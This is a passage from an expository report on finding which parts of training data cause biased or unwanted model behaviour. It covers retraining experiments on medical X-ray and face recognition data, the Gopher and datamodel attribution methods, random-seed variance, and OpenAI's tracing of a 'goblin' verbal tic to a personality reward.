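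All these figures depend on the graph, which the researchers drew from their own understanding of the process. A missing arrow is an assumption that one thing doesn't directly affect another. The method also assumes that the researchers observed every confounder, which they acknowledge is a strong and untestable assumption. The results are better evidence than raw correlations, but a plausible hidden confounder would be a reason to doubt them.

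### Changing the data and retraining

Researchers who can retrain a model don't have to list every confounder, because they decide which models get the skewed data. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise 14 conditions in chest X-rays, using training sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images came from women. Each set had 48,568 images. The men's and women's images included equal numbers of cases of each disease, so changing the share of women did not change how common the diseases were. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data.

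They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Networks trained only on men did consistently worse on women than networks trained only on women, and vice versa. When one sex made up only 25% of the training images, average performance on that sex was significantly lower than with balanced data. Balanced data worked about as well for each sex as data from that sex alone. The pattern also appeared with two other network designs and a second dataset, which makes this strong evidence that the sex ratio affected performance.

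Changing a group's share of a dataset always changes something else too. If the total stays fixed, every added image of a woman replaces one of a man, and if the number of men stays fixed, the dataset grows. An improvement for women might therefore come from more images of women, fewer images of men or a larger dataset. It is best to state exactly which change is meant, since each is a different data intervention and may have a different result. *Representation Matters* does this by defining a group's allocation as its share of a dataset of fixed size.

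Developers who cannot collect more data sometimes give an under-represented group's examples more weight in training. A common weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the data. If women are 20% of the population and 2% of the rows, each woman's row counts ten times. This corrects the average, but it also gives every odd or mislabelled row ten times the influence. In the experiments in *Representation Matters*, weighting helped under-represented groups but improved accuracy less than starting with a well-composed dataset. So a developer who sees little change after weighting can't conclude that the skew was harmless.

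### Swapping pronouns in a language model

Training a large language model from scratch for every experiment would be very expensive. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the models of that name, describes a cheaper experiment. The developers took a copy of each model saved 21 billion tokens before the end of training, replaced the masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones, and finished training on otherwise identical text in the same order. This changed the last 7% of training. They did it for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and for the 1.4-billion model they also changed the last 21% in a separate run.

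They then used the WinoBias test to measure how often each model preferred the stereotyped pronoun for a person in a given occupation. The swap reduced this preference at every model size, and the largest model switched to favouring the pronoun that went against the stereotype. On a second test, the models also became less likely to prefer stereotyped sentences. Their performance on an ordinary language task fell only slightly.

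The experiment shows that pronouns in the training text can affect these preferences, even when the change comes late in training. It is less informative about the effect of the original skew, because replacing every "he" with "she" tilts the text heavily toward female pronouns instead of balancing it. The replacement also creates unusual sentences, such as ones about a King Henry and her wives. Measuring how much of the stereotyping came from the original ratio would require evening out the pronouns for each occupation and leaving the rest of the text alone.

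Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a narrower change, swapping the gender of pronouns only in documents that mentioned the occupations in the test. This was one of three case studies for a general procedure. A researcher picks test questions on which a model shows some behaviour, searches a stretch of the training data for documents that might be responsible, edits them, and trains again from the copy of the model saved just before that stretch. Nadkarni and colleagues count a property of the data as a cause if changing it measurably changes the behaviour, even if other causes exist and the behaviour doesn't disappear. They report that the property they changed was not the only cause in any of their case studies, and that current ways of finding the relevant documents do not fully explain a model's stereotyping.

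### The model in question

These experiments concern models other than the one that made the disputed decision. Suppose a bank trains its loan model ten times on the original files, each time from a different random start, and seven of the ten models refuse a certain woman. The bank then corrects a skew in the files and trains again from the same ten starts, and only two models refuse her. The skew clearly made a refusal more likely, but she wants to know whether the particular model that refused her would have done so without it. Since only two models refuse her after the correction, at least five of the seven original refusals depended on the skew. Hers was probably one of them, but nobody can be sure without repeating the original training run with the corrected files.

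*Position* notes that researchers often confuse the question of what usually happens when somebody reshuffles the data and retrains with the question of how the training examples affected a particular finished model. The answers can differ because examples that come later in training have more influence.

Restarting from a saved copy, as in *Pythia*, comes closer to the model being explained because everything before the change is identical. This is possible only if the developer kept the copy and a record of the order of the data. A company that kept neither can still show that its training procedure tends to produce the fault, which may be enough if it is deciding how to train its next model. Using a smaller model instead is riskier. The pronoun swap affected the largest Pythia model more than the smallest, so testing only the smallest would have underestimated the effect.

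### Rival explanations for a gap in X-ray diagnosis

Larrazabal and colleagues showed that the share of women in the training data affects accuracy for women, but the gap in accuracy between the sexes may still have other causes. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested several possible causes using the same two public datasets, NIH and CheXpert. Some patients in the NIH data had up to 184 images, so the researchers kept one image per patient to prevent a few people from dominating the results. For each disease, they trained separate models on data in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the images came from women, and repeated this with ten random splits.

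If the sex ratio were the only cause of the gap, the models should have done better on whichever sex was in the majority. This did not happen in most combinations of disease and dataset. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, models trained and tested on NIH images did better on men even when all the training images were of women. On CheXpert the pattern was reversed.

Another possible cause was anatomy. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) explains that breast tissue can cast a shadow over the lower lungs, which makes some X-rays of women harder to read even for radiologists. Weng and colleagues cropped the bottom two fifths off every image, leaving only the area above the breasts. Performance dropped slightly for both sexes and the gap remained. Anatomy would also not easily explain why the pneumothorax gap ran in opposite directions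 in the two datasets.

In their most revealing test, Weng and colleagues trained models on one dataset and tested them on the other. Large gaps in pneumothorax diagnosis appeared only when the test images came from NIH, whichever dataset the model had trained on. The gap may therefore come partly from the test images or their labels, and changing the training data would not remove that part. The team also found signs that many NIH images labelled "no finding" did show disease.

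They concluded that the main causes were specific to the datasets and still unknown. One candidate is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), models did worse on pneumothorax patients without a drain and on patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax, presumably because the models had learned to look for the tube. If drains are more common among the men with pneumothorax in a test set than among the women, this shortcut would produce a performance gap between the sexes.

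An investigator cannot rule out every rival explanation, as the last of the five premises appears to require, but can test the known ones and claim only that the skew explains the fault better than they do. The researchers who studied the X-ray gap could not make even this claim, because the explanations they tested did not account for the gap and they had no tested replacement.

### Balanced faces and unbalanced accuracy

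Face recognition is usually less accurate for women than for men, and many people assumed the cause was a shortage of women in the training data. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) tested this in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* They trained 42 models, using two collections of photographs, three loss functions and seven mixes of men and women. They measured how often each model matched two photographs of the same person when set to accept only one false match in 100,000.

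With balanced training data, accuracy was higher for men in 22 of 24 comparisons. The table gives the results on one test set for the most accurate combination of photographs and loss function. All five training sets were the same size.

| Women in the training data | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.91% | 97.71% | 6.80 |
| 75% | 98.59% | 97.57% | 1.02 |
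| 50% | 99.24% | 97.45% | 1.79 |
| 25% | 99.21% | 96.51% | 2.70 |
| 0% | 99.50% | 94.94% | 4.56 |

The gap was smallest with 75% women, and this combination gave the same result on the other three test sets. (The paper's abstract states the opposite, that a mostly male training set minimises the gap, but a 2023 review, *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, agrees with the table.) The share of women matters, since going from none to all raised women's accuracy by almost three points and reversed the gap. But equal numbers did not close the gap, as they should have if a shortage of women were the whole explanation.

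The training sets with more men also included more people aged 50 to 69 and fewer aged 16 to 29, although the researchers thought the difference too small to matter much. In a related paper, Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) looked at other possible causes of the gap and found that it persisted in photographs of people with neutral expressions, level heads and no hair over their foreheads.

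In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) tried 89 training mixes of four groups, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian in their data. Every mix had 5,000 people with 18 photographs each. They measured unfairness by the variance of accuracy across the groups. The variance was 13.53 when the groups were equal in size, and 8.24 when African faces made up 30% and the other three groups were evenly split. Average accuracy was 74.8% in both cases.

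That comparison is weaker than it looks. In a nearly identical mix with 28% African faces, the variance was 12.16, so replacing about 80 Indian people with African people apparently cut it by a third. Such a large effect from such a small change is probably mostly chance, especially since a good result picked from 89 mixes is likely to be partly luck.

The experiments that trained models on a single group are more convincing, because the researchers ran each of them five times. Their most accurate type of model correctly judged 71.8% of pairs of Asian faces when it trained only on Asian faces, and 76.4% when it trained only on Caucasian faces. Something about the Asian training photographs apparently made them less useful, even for recognising Asian people. One difference was that faces filled more of the picture in those photographs than in the test set, and counting the people in each group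 would not reveal this.

### When a group's share matters

Equal numbers from each group are not an obvious target. *Representation Matters* shows that if all groups are equally hard to learn, the dataset with the lowest average error gives minorities more than their share of the population, because a small group gains more from each extra example. For example, if a group's removable error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is its number of examples, its best share of the data is proportional to γ^(2/3), where γ is its share of the population. A group that makes up 10% of the population should then fill about 19% of the dataset, which is more than its population share but less than an equal share.

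More recent experiments support the view that balance in the training data matters a lot for some groups and hardly at all for others. Alloula and colleagues took models already trained on a random sample of the data and trained them further on sets in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. In chest X-rays, including or excluding older patients at this stage did not change accuracy on them. In pictures of skin lesions, a model that got no further images from one of the original collections was almost 10% less accurate on that collection.

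The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data. Some groups that were rare in the first round of training, or had poor results after it, gained nothing. Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share matters when the model represents the group differently from others with the same label. They illustrate this with a model that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. The model can ignore whether a digit is red or green, so training without red digits does little harm. But it has to treat a 3 and a 7 differently even though both are odd, so training without the low digits hurts its accuracy on them.

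To measure the difference, they computed the total variation distance between two groups' embeddings, separately for each label. They proved that if this distance is at most ε, changing the groups' shares can change a group's accuracy by at most

2ε + the change in overall accuracy,

provided the embeddings themselves stay fixed. The bound is loose. Even for red and green digits the measured distance was about 0.08, which would allow a change of 16 points. The better evidence is that the distance was correlated with the actual effect across datasets, including when the researchers trained models from scratch and the effects were up to ten times as large. They also tried two large radiology models. Balancing the images by sex or race made little difference, as the distances had predicted, while balancing them by the type of procedure or the angle of the X-ray raised average accuracy by two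 to three points.

### Two skews that would each be enough

When people say that a skew caused a fault, they can mean any of four things:

- Changing the skew would change how often the fault occurs. This makes it a cause of a rate.
- Without the skew, a particular person would have received a different decision.
- The skew would have produced the fault even if the rest of the data had been sound. This makes it a sufficient cause.
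- Something in society or in the way people collected the data produced the skew, and so lies further back.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. Suppose a bank has records of 100 loans to self-employed women, 60 of whom repaid, and 100 loans to salaried women, 80 of whom repaid. Its model approves a woman if the records show that at least half of the loans to women like her were repaid. The records are skewed in two ways. The archive lost half of the files on women who repaid, and clerks then entered a third of the remaining repaid loans as defaults.

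| Skews in the records | Recorded repayment, self-employed | Recorded repayment, salaried | Women the model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% | None |
| Wrong labels only | 40% | 53% | Self-employed |
| Missing files only | 43% | 67% | Self-employed |
| Both | 29% | 44% | All |

With both skews present, the model refuses every woman. If half of the women who apply are self-employed, correcting either skew would reduce the refusal rate from 100% to 50%, so both are causes of the rate.

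Correcting only the labels or only the missing files would still leave a self-employed woman without a loan, because each skew was sufficient for a refusal. Neither skew on its own therefore made the difference to her result. For a salaried woman, each skew made the difference, because correcting either would have got her the loan, but neither was sufficient for a refusal. A bank that told a self-employed woman "the wrong labels did not affect your result" would be correct in a narrow sense but thoroughly misleading.

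An investigator who corrected one skew at a time would find no effect on self-employed women and might wrongly conclude that the data was not at fault. The bank therefore has to test the corrections together as well. Two skews require four versions of the data, but ten require 1,024, so in practice somebody has to choose which combinations to try.

Suppose that both skews came from the rushed transfer of paper files to a computer. With a careful transfer, the model would have approved the self-employed women, so the transfer was a cause of their refusals even though neither skew made the difference on its own. Retraining can show what the model would have done with sound records, but to show that the transfer damaged the records, the bank would need old files, logs or the memories of its staff. Experiments on the training data are even less able to test claims about causes in society, such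 as unequal pay.

The example also shows that the five premises are too strict a test of whether a skew is a cause at all. For self-employed women, changing either skew alone has no effect, and each skew has a rival that explains the refusals equally well, but the two skews together are plainly responsible. The premise about rivals matters when somebody claims to have found the single cause. The weaker definition that Nadkarni and colleagues use is enough to support the claim that a skew is one cause of a rate, and most of the retraining experiments establish that claim.

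### Predicting the result of a change

*Position* sets a more demanding standard, which is to work out what training data would produce the behaviour a developer wants. One of its open problems is to find what share of the training images should show women if an image generator is to draw them in each profession as often as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics finds them there. Matching the official figure doesn't work, partly because of bias amplification, and the paper states that no current training method gives the desired result.

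A line fitted across different jobs may not predict what happens when a developer changes the data for one of them. Suppose that across many jobs, the share of women in a model's pictures is twice their share in the training data, minus 50 percentage points. A developer who wants 30% women for one job could calculate that the training data needs 40%. But jobs also differ in other ways, such as how often captions mention gender, so changing the images for one job without changing its captions might have a larger or smaller effect than the line predicts. To find out, the developer would have to change the data and retrain the model, perhaps several times.

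The criticism fairly describes the experiments on group shares. Albiero and colleagues tried five mixes and found that 75% women gave the smallest gap, but the best mix sometimes changed with the other loss functions and photographs. Alloula and colleagues can often predict whether a group's share will matter, but they decline to recommend exact ratios because confounders, noise and differences in how informative the examples are would make them unreliable.

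The causal claims may still be right. Larrazabal and colleagues had good evidence that the sex ratio affected their networks, even though they had no formula for the size of the effect. *Position* itself warns that, conversely, a curve fitted to past training runs might predict a result without explaining it. The missing formula matters most for repairs, because a developer who knows that a skew contributes to a fault may still have to train on several versions of the data to find one that fixes it.

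## Finding the part of the data responsible for a fault

Changing a group's share of the data can show that the data matters, but an investigator usually also wants to know which records to look at. A bank with 10,000 loan files cannot check them all. Pradhan and colleagues built Gopher, a system that narrows the search by looking for a part of the training data that can be described briefly, such as "women over 45", and whose removal would make a retrained model fairer.

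### Causal responsibility

Gopher needs a measure of unfairness, F, such as the outcome gap on a set of test cases. Let S be some part of the training data. Under Gopher's definition, S is a root cause of the unfairness if

0 ≤ F(model trained without S) < F(model trained on everything).

The causal responsibility of S is the fraction by which the unfairness falls:

R(S) = [F(everything) − F(without S)] / F(everything).

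Suppose the bank's model reproduces the approval rates in its loan files, which are 60% for the 8,000 men and 50% for the 2,000 women. One branch refused all 200 women who applied there. Without those 200 files, 1,000 of the remaining 1,800 women were approved, or 55.6%, so retraining without them narrows the gap from 10 points to 4.4. The causal responsibility of those files is (10 − 4.4)/10 = 0.56.

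The zero in the definition excludes removals that reverse the bias. If the bank removed the files of 500 refused women, the approval rate for women would be 66.7% and the model would favour them by 6.7 points, so those files would not count as a root cause.

### Searching for readable patterns

Even a small dataset has far too many subsets to test, and most of them have no description a person could use. Gopher therefore considers only patterns, which are conditions joined by "and", such as "sex is female and branch is Northside". The support of a pattern is the share of the training data that fits it. Gopher ranks patterns by responsibility divided by support, a score Pradhan and colleagues call interestingness. For the branch's files, the score is 0.56/0.02 = 28.

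The search starts with single conditions and combines them step by step. It drops any pattern whose support is below a minimum, because adding conditions can't raise its support. It keeps a combination only if its estimated responsibility is higher than that of both patterns it combines. Finally, it goes down the ranking and skips patterns that overlap heavily with one it has already chosen.

The main experiments used a minimum support of 5%, so the search would have skipped the branch's 200 files, which are 2% of the data. Pradhan and colleagues tried a minimum of 1% and found no small patterns that reduced unfairness by much, but this may not hold for other datasets.

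### Estimating the effect without retraining

On a set of German credit records, Gopher found 62,955 candidate patterns when each could have up to six conditions. Retraining the model for each one would take too long, so Gopher estimates the effect with influence functions, a technique from statistics.

Training ends, ideally, where the pulls of all the examples on the parameters balance. The gradient of an example's loss, ∇L, gives the direction and strength of its pull. When somebody removes the example, the parameters shift a little, and the size of the shift depends on how steeply the average loss rises around the balance point. A table of numbers called the Hessian, H, describes that steepness. The estimated shift after removing example z from n examples is

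change in θ ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ).

Gopher then multiplies the shift by the sensitivity of the unfairness measure to each parameter.

A first-order estimate for a group of examples adds up the estimates for its members, which can be inaccurate. Suppose a model predicts that everyone earns the average income in its training data, which is $50,000 for 100 people. Ten of them earn $90,000. The first-order estimate is that removing each one lowers the average by $400, or $4,000 for all ten. The average actually falls by $4,444, because each remaining person counts for more as others are removed. If 50 people earned $90,000 and 50 earned $10,000, removing the high earners would lower the average by $40,000, but the first-order estimate would be half that.

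A second-order estimate accounts for the size of the removed group and how its members interact. It is exact in this example but approximate for real models. On the German data, it came closer to the results of retraining than the first-order estimate did, especially when the removal changed the parameters only slightly.

The estimates can be up to 10,000 times faster than retraining when the removed group is no more than a tenth of the data, but they need preparation first. For a small neural network trained on the Adult income data, the preparation took about 30 minutes and the search another minute, while a single retraining took a little over ten seconds. Estimating therefore saves time only if there are more than about 180 patterns to test, but a search can easily involve thousands.

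The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. These assumptions are reasonable for logistic regression but generally false for neural networks.

### What Gopher found

The German data describes 1,000 bank customers as good or bad credit risks, and a logistic regression trained on it favoured older people. Pradhan and colleagues removed the three top-ranked patterns one at a time and retrained the model:

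| Pattern | Share of training data | Fall in unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 45 or over | 5.00% | 55.2% |
| Men aged 45 or over who had repaid all their credit | 6.25% | 35.8% |
| No other debtors, 1–4 years in the job, 2 years at the address, instalments at 4% of income | 5.13% | 14.8% |

So 5% of the records, no more than 50 people, accounted for over half of the measured unfairness. Each of the three figures measures the effect of removing that pattern alone. They add up to 105.8%, so they can't be read as shares of the total unfairness.

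The 55.2% figure may also be partly due to luck. Gopher searches for patterns that reduce unfairness on the test data, and the paper appears to measure the reduction on the same data. Because the test data includes so few people, the best of thousands of candidate patterns will tend to look better than it is.

Pradhan and colleagues trace the gender gap in the Adult data mainly to the household income recorded for married people, most of whom are men. Removing everyone who is married, about 47% of the data, eliminates almost all the unfairness, but being married is not among Gopher's top three patterns. Those three reduced the neural network's unfairness by only 12.0%, 11.0% and 6.0%.

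The married pattern's low interestingness score is more likely due to Gopher's shortcut than to the pattern's large size. Pradhan and colleagues report that the second-order estimates "greatly underestimated" the true effects for this network. They attribute the low score to size, but a responsibility of nearly 1 divided by 0.47 gives about 2.1, higher than the listed patterns' scores of 1.5, 1.8 and 0.8. If Gopher had scored patterns by retraining, married people should have come first. An investigator who relied on the ranking would have missed the best-known flaw in the dataset.

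### Accurate records can qualify

The definition of a root cause is broad. A removal that cuts the bank's gap from 10 points to 9.99 would qualify. Removing any 200 refused women, from any branches, would also qualify, because the bank's model reproduces the overall rates and those change by the same amount whichever 200 are removed. A responsibility of 0.56 is therefore not evidence that the branch which refused every woman did anything unusual.

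Different sets of records can each be responsible for the whole gap. If the bank removed the records of 333 refused women, the women's approval rate would rise to 60% and match the men's. If it instead removed the records of 1,600 approved men, the men's rate would fall to 50% and match the women's. The two sets have no records in common, every record in them may be accurate, and the bank could choose either set in an enormous number of ways. Most of these sets have no short description, so restricting the search to patterns rules them out, but the remaining patterns can still consist of accurate records.

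In records of 72,548 people stopped by the New York police, Gopher's top pattern was Black people under 25 whom officers stopped outdoors and who did not fit a relevant description. Removing their records reduced the racial gap by 25.6% in a model that predicts who will be frisked. The records may well be accurate. If so, the fault lies in the policing, and deleting them would only remove evidence of it from the training data.

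The older women in the German data may be a similar case. Pradhan and colleagues found that most of the older people in the top two patterns had the label "low risk", and suggested that these records might contain errors. But the women may simply have been reliable customers.

The definition can also miss causes. If two skews would each be enough for a refusal, both get a responsibility of zero. Ranking by interestingness adds a preference for small patterns. Pradhan and colleagues justify this with the extreme case of deleting all the data, which leaves a perfectly fair model that guesses at random but explains nothing. But a large pattern can also be a cause, such as a recording error that affects half of a dataset.

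The definition is rightly based on an intervention. Unlike a count, a responsibility score is specific to this training procedure and this fairness measure, and anyone with the data can check it by retraining. The patterns also help an investigator decide where to look. The bank could pull the branch's 200 files and ask the staff about them. Pradhan and colleagues recommend combining Gopher with error detection and records of where the data came from.

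The researchers also tested whether Gopher could help find planted errors. They added bad records designed to make a model less fair, and a standard outlier detector found none of them. When they clustered the data and ranked the clusters by estimated influence, the top two contained almost 70% of the bad records. This is encouraging for influence estimates, though the test used clusters instead of Gopher's patterns.

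### Changing records instead of removing them

Gopher can also search for the single change that would reduce unfairness most if applied to every record in a pattern, since removing a record does not show what was wrong with it. It estimates the new parameters by taking one step of ordinary training on the changed data, and it allows only values that the column could really contain. In the German data, the best change it found for the top pattern was to edit the records of women aged 45 or over to describe men under 45. This reduced unfairness by 42.0%, compared with 55.2% for removing the records.

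This indicates that age and sex matter in those records, but it would be an odd repair, since the customers really were older women. Gopher also changes only the features, so it cannot suggest the obvious correction to the Adult data, which is to replace the household income in the label with each person's own income.

*On the Cause of Unfairness* (Yao and Liu, 2023) presents a method for estimating how unfairness would differ if a training record had a different group, label or feature value. The investigator chooses which of these to change. The method uses an influence function that subtracts the effect of the original record and adds the effect of the altered one.

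Altering someone's group is harder than altering a label, because a woman's loan application might have listed a different job and income if she had been a man. Yao and Liu train a generative model to turn women's features into plausible men's features, then use the original model's prediction as the new label. This step is questionable because the original model is the one under investigation, and its prediction may contain the same unfairness. They state that their counterfactuals are empirical approximations and that their work is not causal inference.

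To test the method, they replaced the most influential records with altered versions and retrained the model ten times. Changing labels made models much fairer on three real datasets, but not on an artificial one in which every label was correct. After they added wrong labels to the artificial data, changing labels became more effective there. This suggests that wrong labels contributed to the unfairness in the real datasets, which they could not have shown by removing records instead of altering them.

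Relabelling can close an outcome gap even when the old labels were right, so closing the gap does not prove that they were wrong. A bank that marked enough refused women as approved would get equal approval rates whether or not its original records were correct. In another experiment, Yao and Liu planted wrong labels in the Adult data at different rates for different groups, and the method found many more of them than a random selection would have. An investigator can use the method's ranking to decide which labels to check first, but still has to compare them with better evidence.

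### Predicting a model's answer from its training set

Some faults are failures on one group, and the investigator wants to know which examples make the model worse at handling that group. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, approached this with datamodels. A datamodel is a simple formula that predicts how a model would respond to one test case if it had trained on a given set of examples. In its linear form it is a sum:

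predicted score = the sum of τᵢ over every example i in the training set.

The score measures the model's confidence in the right answer, and τᵢ is the weight of training example i for that test case. If a training set has three photographs with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4, the predicted score is 0.3. Without the third photograph, it is 0.7.

Jain and colleagues estimated the weights with TRAK, which compares compressed gradients much as an influence function does. They averaged the results over 100 models, each trained on half of the data. They then averaged the weights over the test cases in each group, gave more importance to the groups with the highest loss, and removed the training examples with a negative total.

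One of their tasks was to classify celebrities' faces as young or old. The training data had about 40,000 photographs of old men and young women, and only 10,000 of young men and old women. The ordinary model classified 56.7% of its worst group correctly. After they removed about 10,000 photographs and retrained, this rose to 75.6%. Balancing the groups meant discarding 30,000 photographs and raised accuracy on the worst group to only 68.5%. So the choice of photographs mattered more than the number in each group.

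Jain and colleagues then used other annotations in the dataset to look for a human-readable description of the harmful photographs. Categories such as "young with grey hair" and "old with bushy eyebrows" stood out. Removing all the photographs in the five worst categories gave 68.4%, a gain of about 12 points, compared with 19 from choosing photographs individually.

They also noticed many labelling errors among these photographs, such as a person with platinum blond hair labelled as having grey hair. But the model was learning to predict age and never used the hair labels, so errors in them could not have caused its failures.

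### Attribution in language models

Retraining a large language model for every suspect document is too expensive, so developers rely on estimates of each document's effect, which few people have checked. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked such estimates on small GPT-2-type models in *Under the Influence*. They trained each model twice, once on all the text and once without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact. They kept the test questions that only the model trained on all the text got right, then tested whether influence functions could pick out the removed sentences from a sample of about five million.

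For their largest model trained on mixed text, the share of relevant sentences among the ten ranked highest varied greatly:

| What the model had learned | Best result for influence functions |
|---|---|
| Sentences such as "there are few cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" | up to 51% |
| Facts such as the capital of a country | 35% |
| Matching "himself" or "herself" to a person | 30% |

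A keyword search found the right sentences every time for "himself" and "herself". These results also depended on comparing each correct sentence with an incorrect version of it, and an investigator often has no such pair. For some of the patterns, influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough.

The low figure for facts is partly due to the test. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names in a fact, such as Paris without France. These sentences may have helped, since a model trained on many sentences containing "Paris" is more likely to give it as an answer. Removing the supporting sentences also lowered accuracy on the facts tested by only three to four points, so the models could get most of the answers without them. Still, Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions could lead to "unwarranted blame" for data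 that did not cause a behaviour.

Different methods can also trace a fault to different data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven base models fine-tuned (trained further) for five tasks. Some methods used gradients, and others used a model's internal states, a separate embedding model or the words that texts share. Schoenegger and Roth tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. When the two methods were of different kinds, the predictions were right more than 65% of the time only between shared-word and embedding methods. They point out that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the desired claim.

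No method is obviously best for settling such disagreements. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark whose tasks include finding toxic or biased training text, reports that no method does best on every task and that simple alternatives are sometimes good enough. Accuracy also depends on how the query is worded. In *DataDignity* (2026), a program trained to trace answers to their source put the right document in its top ten about 77% of the time for plain queries, but only 14% to 22% for indirect ones.

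### The same data with a different seed

Training a neural network involves chance. The parameters start at random values, and the program shuffles the examples. A number called the seed controls both, so two runs with different seeds can produce different models from identical data. Suppose a developer trains a model with five seeds, removes some suspicious records and trains again with the same seeds:

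| Seed | Gap with all data | Gap after removal | Causal responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 points | 7 points | 13% |
| 2 | 11 points | 5 points | 55% |
| 3 | 6 points | 9 points | −50% |
| 4 | 9 points | 6 points | 33% |
| 5 | 11 points | 8 points | 27% |

The average gap falls from 9 points to 7, a responsibility of 22%. A developer who had tried only the second seed would have blamed these records for more than half of the gap, while trying only the third would have suggested that the records made the model fairer. The choice of seed matters much less for the logistic regression in Gopher's German experiment, because its loss has a single lowest point that every seed should reach.

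*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that language models fine-tuned on the same instructions with three different random seeds differed moderately in how strongly they showed human-like reasoning errors. Averaging over the seeds revealed more consistent patterns. A change in behaviour after removing some data is therefore evidence that the data was responsible only if it is larger than the ordinary difference between seeds.

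This randomness also affects attribution scores. *f-INE* (2025) shuffled the training data with different seeds and found that influence functions, TRAK and a third gradient method each selected rather different examples from one run to the next. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how the data affects the whole range of models that training could produce. An example might make an extreme result more likely without changing the average result, and a comparison of averages would miss this.

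Changing the random seed can even reverse a conclusion. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tried to trace a behaviour to particular outputs that a model had produced during reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for some of its outputs. On all three seeds, the main score missed the standard the researchers had set in advance. On one seed it first reached 0.624, where 0.5 is chance, but a fresh set of outputs from the same saved model gave 0.526, which they could not distinguish from chance.

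Some results are more stable. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces internal parts of a language model to training examples, reports highly consistent rankings across seeds. Broad conclusions also tend to vary less than detailed ones. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the overall direction of the results was fairly stable, but the top-ranked features depended on which 2,000 test prompts were used.

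Adding up influence scores by source can make them slightly more stable. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied tabular models trained on artificial data, and compared rankings of single training tasks with rankings of the processes that generated them. The stability of influence scores across seeds and saved copies of the model was 0.85 for tasks and 0.91 for processes. But two methods can each give stable rankings and still disagree about which data was responsible, so an investigator who gets the same answer from every seed should also try another method.

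## Faults that build up over several stages of training

Influence functions and similar methods score the examples in one training set. But developers train current language models in several stages, each with a different kind of data, so these models have several training distributions.

| Stage | What the model trains on | What it learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trillions of words, mostly from the web | Predict the next token |
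| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with example answers | Answer in the same way |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, with a record of which one somebody preferred | Give the preferred kind of answer more often |
| Reinforcement learning | Its own answers, each with a score called a reward | Give answers that score highly |

Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training". Some also add mid-training, a shorter run on selected text, between the two.

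Preference data has three distributions of its own. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the probability of one record as

P(prompt) × P(answer A, answer B | prompt) × P(choice | prompt, answer A, answer B).

If both answers in every pair use emojis equally often, the data contains no preference for or against emojis, however many appear in it.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the training data during training, so the data does not exist beforehand. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a certain unusual word, and each round of training multiplies the odds of such an answer by 1.5 because the reward slightly favours it. After ten rounds, about 37% of the answers contain the word, even though no person wrote a dataset in which it was common. If the developer then saves those answers as examples for the next model, an investigator who counts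 words in that model's fine-tuning data will find the skew there, but the reward that produced it may no longer be in use.

### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar case. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked them to include creature words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These figures confirmed the habit and showed roughly when it grew, but OpenAI didn't find it alarming at the time and says it may have started earlier.

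The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. OpenAI broke down ChatGPT's responses by the personality the user selected. Under one option, Nerdy, the model's instructions were to be a playful mentor and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI reasoned that a general internet fashion for goblins would have spread the mentions more evenly. That is a fair argument against pretraining text as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. The Nerdy instructions might bring out goblins in any model, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk about fantasy games more than other people do. The growth over time is harder to explain in either of these ways. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* reproduces an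 OpenAI chart showing that goblin references under Nerdy rose by 3,881.4%, or about fortyfold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Unless the instructions or the users changed a great deal in those few months, something in training must have changed.

OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers its models had produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

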